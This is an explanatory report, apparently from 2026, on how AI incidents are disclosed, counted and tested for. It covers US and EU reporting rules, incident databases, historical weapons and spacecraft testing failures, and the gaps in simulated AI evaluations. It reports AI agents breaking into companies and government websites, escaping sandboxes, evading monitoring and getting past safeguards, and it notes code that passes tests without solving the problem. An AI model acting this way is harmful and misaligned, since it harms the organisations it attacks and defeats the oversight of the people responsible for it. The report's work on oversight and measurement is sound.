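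The SEC's rule didn't apply to the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had no listed shares. If it had been listed, it would first have had to decide whether the breach met the SEC's definition of an incident, which covers unauthorised events on a company's own systems, or conducted through them, that put those systems or the information on them at risk. The agents attacked another company, but they also moved through OpenAI's own network, so the breach could well have met the definition. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the breach was material. Because it was hoping for a share offering, it would have had trouble arguing that investors wouldn't care.

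A giant company can much more easily avoid disclosure under the same test. Alphabet, which owns Google, is listed, but Gemini's intrusions into three companies in May could have been very serious for those companies and still too small to matter to Alphabet's shareholders. Because the SEC's rule protects investors, a developer's size affects what it must disclose even when the harm to outsiders is the same.

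Anthropic will come under the rule if it goes ahead with its planned share offering.

Other general laws fill some of the gaps. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products, including by hiding known security weaknesses. The main federal law against hacking is less useful. Fischer and Presta note that prosecutors must prove that someone intended to gain unauthorised access, and it is hard to say who had that intent when an AI agent acts by itself.

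### Bills in Congress

Of the bills, the FRONTIER Act would change the most. A bipartisan group of House members introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI linked itself to the breach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with a developer's size, from incident reporting to independent audits.

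As introduced, the bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state laws use the same term, but the bill's definition includes loss of control of a model even if nobody gets hurt. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified, unless a court read "loss of control" very narrowly. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the officials who receive these reports would have no power under the bill to demand documents, so they would have to rely on what developers chose to tell them.

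The FRONTIER Act would also replace the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would follow one definition instead of three nearly identical ones. States could no longer go further, which California is now considering.

In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). He also called the process "frustratingly slow".

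Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, has introduced a rival bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* sets out its terms. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity. This includes attempts to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, even if they fail. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

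According to CNA, senators are considering a different approach that would require developers to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. None of these proposals appears to have become law by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

### A White House demand without a penalty

The White House has used much stronger language than Congress. On 9 October, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force said their demand for immediate disclosure and remedy was "not optional" (full statement in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). They didn't cite a law that requires it, define an incident, or say what would happen to a company that didn't report one.

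The statement refers to the White House accord of September, a set of voluntary commitments that the government had obtained from leading developers and that President Trump called "morally binding". It is hard to find a legal duty in the statement. Developers may still obey it, because the government buys their products and can make life difficult for them in other ways, so they have reason to fear angering the White House if they are caught disobeying.

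The task force's later work supports the reading that the process is not mandatory in law, since the task force is still considering whether to make it so. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether the law should require developers to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get past their safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, cited the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting.

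For now, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a channel for developers to send the government early warnings. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued gentler, voluntary guidance on control incidents, in which an agent compromises its operator's limits without instruction. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance asks developers to meet any legal duties they have, voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, and tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. It also asks them to preserve models and test environments to the extent that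 an investigation needs them.

The guidance is voluntary, but it covers more of what went wrong in 2026 than any of the laws in force. A developer that followed it would have reported the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and probably the wiki posts.

### Have any reports under these laws become public?

Legally required reports have apparently not been how the public learns of AI incidents. GovAI wrote in September that the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, the developers themselves, the companies breached and government evaluators. OpenAI's notice to the EU was the only confirmed report to a regulator under an AI law, and its contents don't seem to be public.

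California's law exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must instead publish an annual summary that combines the reports and omits the developers' names. If the office interprets the definition as its colleagues did for Hugging Face, the first summary may cover very few incidents.

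## How much of what goes wrong reaches the public record?

Regulators keep most reports of AI incidents confidential, so people who want to know how often AI systems fail usually turn to public databases. Researchers mostly use three, and all three get most of their cases from the press.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is crowdsourced, and its editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. Editors choose the cases in the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead clusters news stories, and an AI system summarises each cluster.

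*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents in the AIID in October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined all three collections in September 2026. Screening the OECD's clusters for actual harm and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

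These totals depend on what counts as one incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a hacking test 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. The AIID records all of this as one incident. The OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) is a single entry covering break-ins by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

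Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries included six individual cases, three safety tests and three much broader accounts, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. They estimated that the entries represented 2 cases for 2024 and between about 10,000 and 110,000 for 2025. Much of that increase probably came from OpenAI publishing a figure, since the problem surely didn't grow five-thousand-fold in a year.

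### Which incidents go missing?

Several people had to pass on the news of the late valve before it could reach the public. For an AI incident to reach the public record, journalists also have to report it and database editors have to include it. The incidents in this table are invented, and each stops being passed on at a different stage.

| What has to happen | An incident that drops out |
|---|---|
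| Someone notices the harm | A chatbot gives thousands of people slightly bad advice about their pensions |
| Someone connects it with AI | A job applicant never learns that software rejected her |
| Someone who knows tells an outsider | An engineer finds that an agent left its sandbox, and her company keeps the log |
| A journalist thinks it is worth a story | A hospital's scheduling model wastes an hour of nurses' time every day |
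| The database picks up the story | A local paper covers a wrongful arrest in a language the database rarely searches |
| An editor accepts it as an incident | An agent almost deletes a company's records, but somebody stops it |

Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built from news overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent harms that build up slowly or affect many people slightly. Failures inside AI companies are especially easy to miss because there may be no victim to contact the press.

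Some incidents are also reported late. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 incidents involving self-driving cars in the AIID and found an average reporting delay of 170 days, even though car crashes are among the most visible AI failures. Any chart of incidents will therefore tend to undercount the most recent months.

### Do warnings to investors fill the gap?

Companies listed in the US must tell investors about their material risks and can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these risk disclosures with the public record of AI incidents, sorting both into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For each incident, they checked whether the company that supplied or used the AI system had warned about that type of risk beforehand. They also checked whether the company warned about it in its next regular filing or reported the incident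 separately. They could make both checks for 1,901 incidents.

Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching worked. In the first, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's owner, Alphabet, mentioned that type of risk in its filings before and after, so the incident counts as covered. In the second, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Neither filing mentioned that type of risk, so the incident counts as missed.

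| Did the company's filings mention the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

An incident counts as "covered" if the company's filing mentions that kind of harm, so the incident itself may not appear. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Only about 1% of incidents led a company to add incident-specific details to its warning, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

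Filings missed half of the incidents when risks were sorted into 24 types. They missed 42% with 7 types, and still missed 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted as a match. Two AI models did most of the sorting, but their results closely matched those of human coders on samples of the data.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors or is attacked, but only 2% of social harms, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. The researchers attribute this gap to the law, which requires companies to disclose what matters to investors. A faulty chatbot can hurt the company that runs it by driving away customers or prompting a lawsuit. When a harm spreads across a whole society, no single victim is well placed to make the company pay, and investors may never notice it. Regulators could change this by penalising companies for social harms.

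Omitting such harms from a filing isn't concealment in the sense used here, since investors have no particular right to hear about harms that won't affect the company's value. The study couldn't have detected much concealment, because all the incidents it examined were already public. It also probably leaves out most incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares.

More warnings won't necessarily make filings more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a count in which 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% did in 2025. In cybersecurity, companies that warned about risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but the link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to give warnings regardless of their exposure.

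### What outsiders found by looking

In September 2026, researchers led by Transluce, an independent AI lab, found traces of agent activity from well before the Hugging Face break-in. They searched the records of urlquery.net, a free service that scans web addresses for security threats, and identified about 30,000 scans that AI agents may have requested between November 2025 and September 2026 (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*).

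The earliest clear case dates from 6 March, about two months before the intrusion into the software library RubyGems began. An agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one method after another to get them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) also describes bursts of cruder requests for theme park data and Thai government statistics in November 2025, but the researchers were less sure that these came from the same agents.

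Most of the 30,000 scans were not hacking attempts. The researchers found three attempts to hack public data providers and no evidence that any exploited a weakness. They could link only some of the activity to OpenAI, which acknowledged part of it and said it was reviewing incidents, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*. But the records are incomplete, because the service lets account holders keep their scans private and agents had tried to register for an account.

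A week later the researchers searched a second source, a Portuguese web archive, and found two more failed hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and one against Canada's national archives (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). Agents had also aggressively probed many other US government sites. The researchers found no case in which an agent obtained information that wasn't already public.

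Volunteers looking into the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with posts also found more cases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours of the first story, one of them was sharing other sites where agents had posted. By mid-October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* included an entry on models from other developers, including Grok 4.5, and another on activity whose model and operator nobody had identified. Researchers find more cases in almost every new place they search, so the public record is far from complete.

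### The tens of thousands of events under review

AI companies can search records that outsiders can't. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said that models had got past safeguards, left sandboxes, set up message boards, hijacked websites, written prompts for themselves or tried to avoid monitoring.

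The total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. In some of the tests, developers were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs where it couldn't complete the task any other way. Developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At a rate of 1.5%, two million runs would produce 30,000 attempts.

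Tens of thousands of events are therefore less alarming than as many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would be. But "not known to have caused harm" is weak reassurance while the companies are still reading their logs. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors had covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. OpenAI also said that reviewing its agents' activity would take months, and that it had been notifying dozens of third parties.

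A serious event can be hard to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company had to search that many transcripts to identify four cases in which models had reached the open internet without authorisation. One of the four dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after disclosing the other three.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

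Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, and then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database has therefore caught 60 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all incidents, the total must be 300 / 0.3, or 1,000. In general,

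total = (first list × second list) / number on both

The two databases contain 440 different incidents between them, so about 560 are on neither list.

This reasoning assumes that an incident's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. That assumption is badly wrong for databases that draw on the same news, because a widely reported incident will probably be on both lists. In the next example, the lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but some incidents got much more press coverage than others.

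| | True number | First list | Second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 300 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Barely reported | 1,500 | 150 | 100 | 10 |
| All incidents | 1,800 | 300 | 200 | 60 |

Within each row the two lists are independent, and the formula gives the right answer. For the bottom row it still gives 1,000, although there were 1,800 incidents. The famous cases inflate the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Another 5,000 incidents that never reached the press wouldn't change the estimate, because they couldn't appear on either list.

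Copying between databases has the same effect. If editors of the second list had copied entries from the first and raised the overlap to 120, the estimate would fall to 500. Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If the databases describe the same events so differently that nobody recognises 20 of the 60 matches, it rises to 1,500. For lists built from the same news, though, the shared source is probably the larger problem, so it is safer to treat the result as a rough minimum.

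A second list of incidents that didn't come from the press would help a great deal in estimating how many the public record misses. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and Abraham and colleagues used those reports as a benchmark for the AIID. For AI agents, an auditor could take the cases that outsiders found in public web records and check how many the developer had already logged. If the developer had logged 40 out of 50, its monitoring would look fairly good, at least for events that leave public traces.

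### What a rising or falling count can mean

The number of incidents in a database depends on how much people use AI, how many incidents it causes per use, and what share of them the database records. Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents one year and the databases record 10% of them, or 100. The next year people use AI twice as much, it causes 1,200 incidents, and the databases record 15%, or 180. The public count rises by 80% even though the number of incidents per use falls by 40%.

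A falling count is just as hard to interpret. AI systems may have become safer, or journalists may have moved on to another subject. Employees may also have become afraid to report problems, as staff seem to have been in the hospital units that recorded few errors in Edmondson's study.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals as long as reporting biases stay about the same, but those biases changed in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, developers went back through old logs, OpenAI introduced a new disclosure policy, and volunteers began searching for traces of agents. Recorded incidents would therefore be expected to rise sharply that autumn even if the models' behaviour had not changed since the spring.

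A count of correctly recorded incidents still gives a minimum for the true number, and it can show that a type of failure happens. To judge whether that failure is becoming more common, one must also estimate how much people use the systems involved. The UK AI Security Institute could do this on a small scale because it knew it had run its test 122 times. Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, and giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

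## What did live tests find that simulation had missed?

People can report or hide a failure only after someone has found it. Engineers look for failures with simulations and live tests, and each method misses some, for reasons that differ between the two.

A simulation can reveal unexpected effects of the causes its builders included, but it can't reveal causes they left out. Suppose the engine company builds a computer model of its oxygen valve that includes pressure, temperature and wear, and engineers run it 100,000 times with different values of each. They may discover an unexpected combination that makes the valve close late. But if the real valve sticks because a supplier changed the lubricant, and the model doesn't include lubricant, the simulation won't show that failure however many times they run it.

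A live firing uses the real lubricant, so the valve can stick even if nobody thought of that possibility. But firings are expensive, and a few successes prove little. If an engine fails with probability p at each firing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually consider such a run implausible if its chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 therefore gives the largest plausible p, which is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper that recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, credits it to a 1983 article by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

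After 12 clean launches, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 25% (22% by the exact formula). It would take about 3,000 launches without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Trident's 161 successful launches in a row put the upper limit on its failure rate at just under 2%. The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If every trial leaves out the same part of real use, a long run of successes gives no evidence about that part.

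### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo on US submarines when the country entered the Second World War in December 1941. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance had fired it many times on a test range at Newport, Rhode Island, but these tests were partly simulations. Most of the torpedoes carried an exercise head filled with liquid instead of a warhead, so that they would float at the end of the run and the navy could reuse them.

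*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's own history of the war, explains why tests with exercise heads did not reveal that the torpedo ran too deep. The bureau had increased the explosive charge from 507 pounds to 668, so the exercise head no longer matched the warhead, and the heavier torpedo ran deeper. Testers measured depth with a recorder that relied on water pressure, as the torpedo's own depth control did. Both devices sat where the pressure differed from that at the torpedo's true depth, so when the torpedo ran too deep, the recorder showed that it was running correctly. Testers sometimes fired torpedoes through nets and got depths that disagreed with the recorder's, but they trusted the recorder because nets hang unevenly in a current.

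The torpedo also had a secret magnetic exploder, which was supposed to set off the warhead underneath a ship. In 1926 the navy tested it by sinking an old submarine. *Torpedoes* reports that the first shot succeeded, whereas the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* reports two shots, one of which failed. The navy didn't repeat this destructive test before the war.

| Fault | Why peacetime tests missed it | How it came to light |
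|---|---|---|
| The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep | Light exercise heads, and a recorder with the same error as the depth control | Firings through nets in mid-1942 |
| The magnetic exploder went off too early | Most tests took place at one magnetic latitude, without a live warhead | Crews saw early explosions once they had corrected the depth |
| The contact exploder failed on square hits | Engineers had strengthened a spring in the late 1930s, but torpedoes then became faster | Duds in combat, then firings into a cliff in 1943 |

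Each fault in the torpedoes hid the next one. While they passed far below their targets, nobody could tell that the exploders were unreliable. When crews switched off the magnetic exploder in 1943, they found that the simple contact mechanism also failed, and that a hit at a right angle was more likely to be a dud than a glancing one.

Submarine captains had complained from the first weeks of the war, and the bureau at first blamed them. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the south-west Pacific, ordered the net tests that proved the depth error. By then, according to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes with very little success, and the navy had removed some captains from command for poor results.

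The bureau did have some grounds for doubt. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their shots and others with less than 10%, using the same equipment. A fleet report in mid-1943 listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. The captains had the best evidence of the fault, but some hid part of it from the bureau by falsifying their records. Cox writes that captains who had been refused permission to switch off the magnetic exploder did it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to justify using so many torpedoes.

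*Torpedoes* attributes the bureau's resistance to misplaced confidence, not to a wish to cover up old mistakes. The bureau was judging itself, but this explanation is believable because the recorder's false readings had given its staff a reason to trust the torpedo. In 1943 the bureau's chief, Admiral Blandy, ordered that no torpedo device should become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle. He added that much of this work could have been done years earlier, even on a peacetime budget.

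### Live fire against the Bradley

Forty years later, the US military was again buying weapons without testing them in realistic conditions. It mostly used computer models to estimate how well a vehicle would survive a hit. *Live Fire Testing* (1987), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, traced the data behind the armoured-vehicle models to Canadian trials that ended in 1959. The models' main output, the probability that a hit would destroy the target, depended largely on engineers' judgement.

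In 1984 the Defense Department started a programme to fire Soviet weapons at American vehicles and aircraft loaded with fuel and ammunition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had questioned the need for the programme, partly because they thought simulations had generally been successful. But it was hard to know whether the simulations had been successful without live results to compare them with.

The dispute came to centre on the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. The parties disagreed about whether testers should pick the shots that would yield the most information from a handful of vehicles, or pick shots without bias to see what combat would do to the vehicle. GAO thought no technical solution could reconcile supporters of modelling with supporters of live fire, because they wanted different things from the tests.

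According to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle*, the official who monitored the first shots reported that most anti-armour weapons did considerable damage and that the ammunition stored inside the vehicle would be a major hazard to the crew. He also said that the Army had avoided a catastrophic loss by aiming away from critical areas. The Army later rearranged the ammunition because of the test results, GAO reported in *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987).

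The risk that stored ammunition might explode was easy to foresee, but the shots made it hard to ignore. GAO found that tests on loaded targets had also produced several results that nobody had predicted and that other methods might have missed. It also thought critics had somewhat overstated how badly the models performed.

Congress settled part of the argument in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1987. It barred a major new system from going beyond low-rate initial production until the military has loaded it with all the fuel and explosives it would carry in combat and fired likely enemy weapons at it. The tests must happen early enough for designers to fix any flaws they reveal. The defence secretary can waive the tests only by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The president can also waive them in wartime.

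Even under the law, live-fire testing was too expensive to replace models. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the Army planned to fire too few rounds from some likely weapons for the results to be statistically significant. The Army intended to analyse those results with computer models.

### Starliner's first flight

Boeing's Starliner, a capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, first flew in December 2019, without a crew. Soon after it separated from its rocket, it missed the engine firing that should have put it into a stable orbit. It had set its clock from the rocket's computer hours too early, so its software behaved as if the firing had already happened. By the time controllers corrected this, the capsule had burned too much fuel to reach the station.

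In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, the programme's manager, John Mulholland, explains that Boeing tested the software in segments because a single simulated run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. Boeing's joint simulation with the rocket's maker stopped when the capsule separated. Mulholland said the missed firing would have shown up if the simulation had continued for "a number of minutes longer".

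The timer error led engineers to review the rest of the software while the capsule was in orbit, and they found a more dangerous fault. Before re-entry, Starliner drops its service module, which holds most of its thrusters. The module's controller then needs a new map of which thrusters and valves to use, but Boeing had loaded only the map for the joined spacecraft. After separation, the module could have hit the crew capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing's test missed the fault because it used an emulator, a software stand-in for the controller, which also lacked the right map. The real controller was in New Mexico for an engine test at the time. Engineers had it back by the time of the flight, reproduced the fault on the ground and sent up a correction before the capsule returned.

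The flight directly exposed only the timer fault. If the timer had worked, engineers might not have looked for the second fault until the module hit the capsule. According to The Space Review, neither NASA nor Boeing had publicly reported the second fault before a NASA safety panel revealed it early in 2020.

A good simulation could have found both faults, so they are evidence against Boeing's simulations more than against the method. The communication failures on the same flight are a better example of the method's limits. Starliner had trouble connecting with NASA's relay satellites 37 times, 36 of them over northern Europe and Russia. NASA traced the problem to radio interference. Boeing could have simulated interference in general, but it could not have reproduced the effects of this source without knowing about it.

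Investigators eventually made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. One was to run an end-to-end test before every flight (NASASpaceflight, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, 2020). In April 2021, flight controllers rehearsed the next mission from 26 hours before launch through landing.

A live test helps little if nobody follows up on what it finds. Scientific American reports that the uncrewed flights of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2019 and 2022 both revealed unexpected thruster problems, but NASA went ahead with a crewed flight in 2024. Propulsion trouble on that flight led NASA to bring the capsule back empty, and the two astronauts came home months later in another company's spacecraft. According to The Space Review, NASA's administrator later wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

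### What simulation does better

An engineer can simulate a cabin fire without endangering a crew, or a once-in-a-century storm without waiting for one. She can also repeat a run exactly, then change one value to see its effect, which is almost impossible in live testing when the previous shot destroyed the vehicle. GAO also pointed out that models can be used before a system is built, when design changes cost least.

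Some live tests are unacceptable however useful their results would be. The United States last exploded a nuclear warhead in a test in 1992, but the heads of its weapons laboratories must still judge every year whether the warheads would work. Their scientists take ageing warheads apart to look for changes. They also run experiments that squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and check computer models against records from more than 1,000 past explosions.

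They then compare the margin with the uncertainty for each critical step in the explosion. Suppose one stage must release at least 100 units of energy to set off the next, and their best estimate is 130. The margin is 30. If the estimate could be wrong by 10, the margin is three times the uncertainty, which is reassuring. If it could be wrong by 40, the warhead might fail.

This method depends on the old test explosions, because they showed which causes the models needed to include. It can't allow for a form of ageing that nobody has recognised, because the estimate of uncertainty would leave it out. The more a replacement part differs from a design tested in an explosion, the less the old results can support it. A new kind of system with no record of live tests would be much harder to certify this way.

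### Predicting the result before the shot

Engineers can combine simulation and live tests by using the model to predict each live result and then scoring the prediction. GAO found no clear criteria for success in the Bradley dispute, and both sides claimed support from the same data. Writing down the prediction and the scoring rule before the test makes it harder for opposing sides to claim the same result.

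The score should apply to individual shots, because a model can get the average right and still be wrong about every shot. For example, it might predict that five of ten shots will disable a vehicle, when only the other five do.

If the model gives probabilities, a common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where an event counts as 1, its absence counts as 0, and lower scores are better. A prediction that a shot has a 20% chance of igniting the ammunition scores 0.04 if nothing ignites and 0.64 if it does. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so a model with a higher average score is worse than no model.

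A wrong prediction is often the most valuable result, because it may reveal a cause that the model's builders left out. They can add the cause and run the model thousands of times to see where else it matters. GAO doubted that live fire would ever supply enough data to validate the military's models fully, but it thought the accumulated results could show whether revisions were improving the models. By the rule of three, 12 correct predictions in a row are still compatible with a model that is wrong about a quarter of the time.

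### The test that nobody runs

A follow-on decision can influence which tests managers choose. Suppose the company's engine fails in one firing out of ten. A campaign of 12 firings has a 72% chance of producing at least one failure, but a campaign of three has a 27% chance. A manager who cuts the campaign to three hasn't made the engine any safer, but he will probably have a clean record to show the minister and no failure to conceal, which is why strategic ignorance is attractive.

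Choosing a simulation over a live test can also hide a failure, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the motive was cost or fear of the result. The Army aimed away from the Bradley's critical areas, which spared the programme the sight of a vehicle blowing up. It also saved a vehicle for further shots, and GAO found that a shortage of targets was the main constraint on live-fire testing. But GAO noted that such tests cost a very small percentage of a programme's total budget, so expense is a poor reason for a large programme to skip them altogether.

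GAO estimated that the Army would have bought 5,000 of its 6,882 Bradleys by the time live-fire testing ended in 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. By then, a bad result could lead to modifications but hardly to a different vehicle. The 1987 law addressed this by requiring the test before full production. A defense secretary who wants to waive the test in peacetime must also tell Congress, which leaves a record of the decision.

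## Do AI evaluations in simulated settings miss failures?

AI developers rely heavily on simulation to test models before release, partly because a simulated test that goes wrong hurts nobody. In the simplest tests, the model answers a fixed set of questions and a computer scores the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on medical questions and on difficult conversations modelled on real ones.

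A fixed conversation doesn't change in response to what the model writes, so developers also use simulated users, often played by a second AI model. OpenAI uses simulated users for long conversations about self-harm and emotional dependence, where a problem may appear only after many replies.

Developers test agents by giving them tasks and tools inside a sandbox. OpenAI put Astra into realistic workplace software, such as email and sales systems, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely. Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or data leaks, in 3.4% of these tests, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI also gave the models its usual rules about when to ask for approval, the rates fell to 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol.

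OpenAI chose hard cases for many of its tests, so these rates don't estimate how often things go wrong in ordinary use. The tests could also miss a failure completely by leaving out its cause, as the model of the oxygen valve left out the lubricant. It is hard to tell from a score how much a test leaves out, but researchers have sometimes measured this by replacing one artificial part of a test with a real one.

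### Real people and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues did this for medical advice in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in 2026. Doctors wrote ten cases, each describing a person with symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain what might be wrong in one of these cases and what the person should do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some participants consulted one of three AI models, while others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

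When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in at most about a third of cases, which was no better than people without them. The users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right condition from several that the model suggested.

The researchers also had an AI model play the patient. These simulated patients did considerably better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted where real people would fail. A simulated patient tends to write clearly and mention the symptoms in its instructions, whereas a worried person at home may not know which symptoms matter.

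The participants were also stand-ins for patients. Someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or panic. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But the descriptions and the models stayed the same while the user changed, so the study is good evidence that the choice of user made a large difference.

OpenAI's simulated users are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI checks every reply in the conversation, not just the last. This test may reveal failures that ordinary people would rarely provoke, but it is less suited to finding failures that happen because someone forgot to mention something.

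### Code that passes its tests

A simulation also needs a rule for deciding whether the model has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, gives the model 500 problems from public software projects and uses automated tests to check its solutions. Maintainers of real projects apply a different standard, because they have to keep working with the code afterwards.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each solution. They accepted only 68% of the human-written solutions this time, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

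Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their automated test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Other solutions didn't fix the problem or broke something else, which would matter much more in a safety-critical programme. METR notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

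Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that project members often write tests to check one specific change, and such tests may reject other valid solutions. In a small sample, METR found this error in only 1 of 27 problems, so the automated tests in its study erred mostly by being too lenient.

A scoring rule may reward something irrelevant, such as length. On HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks for clinicians, longer answers can earn more points because they have more chances to satisfy the marking criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Without such a correction, a developer could publish an inflated score without concealing anything.

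### When a model recognises the test

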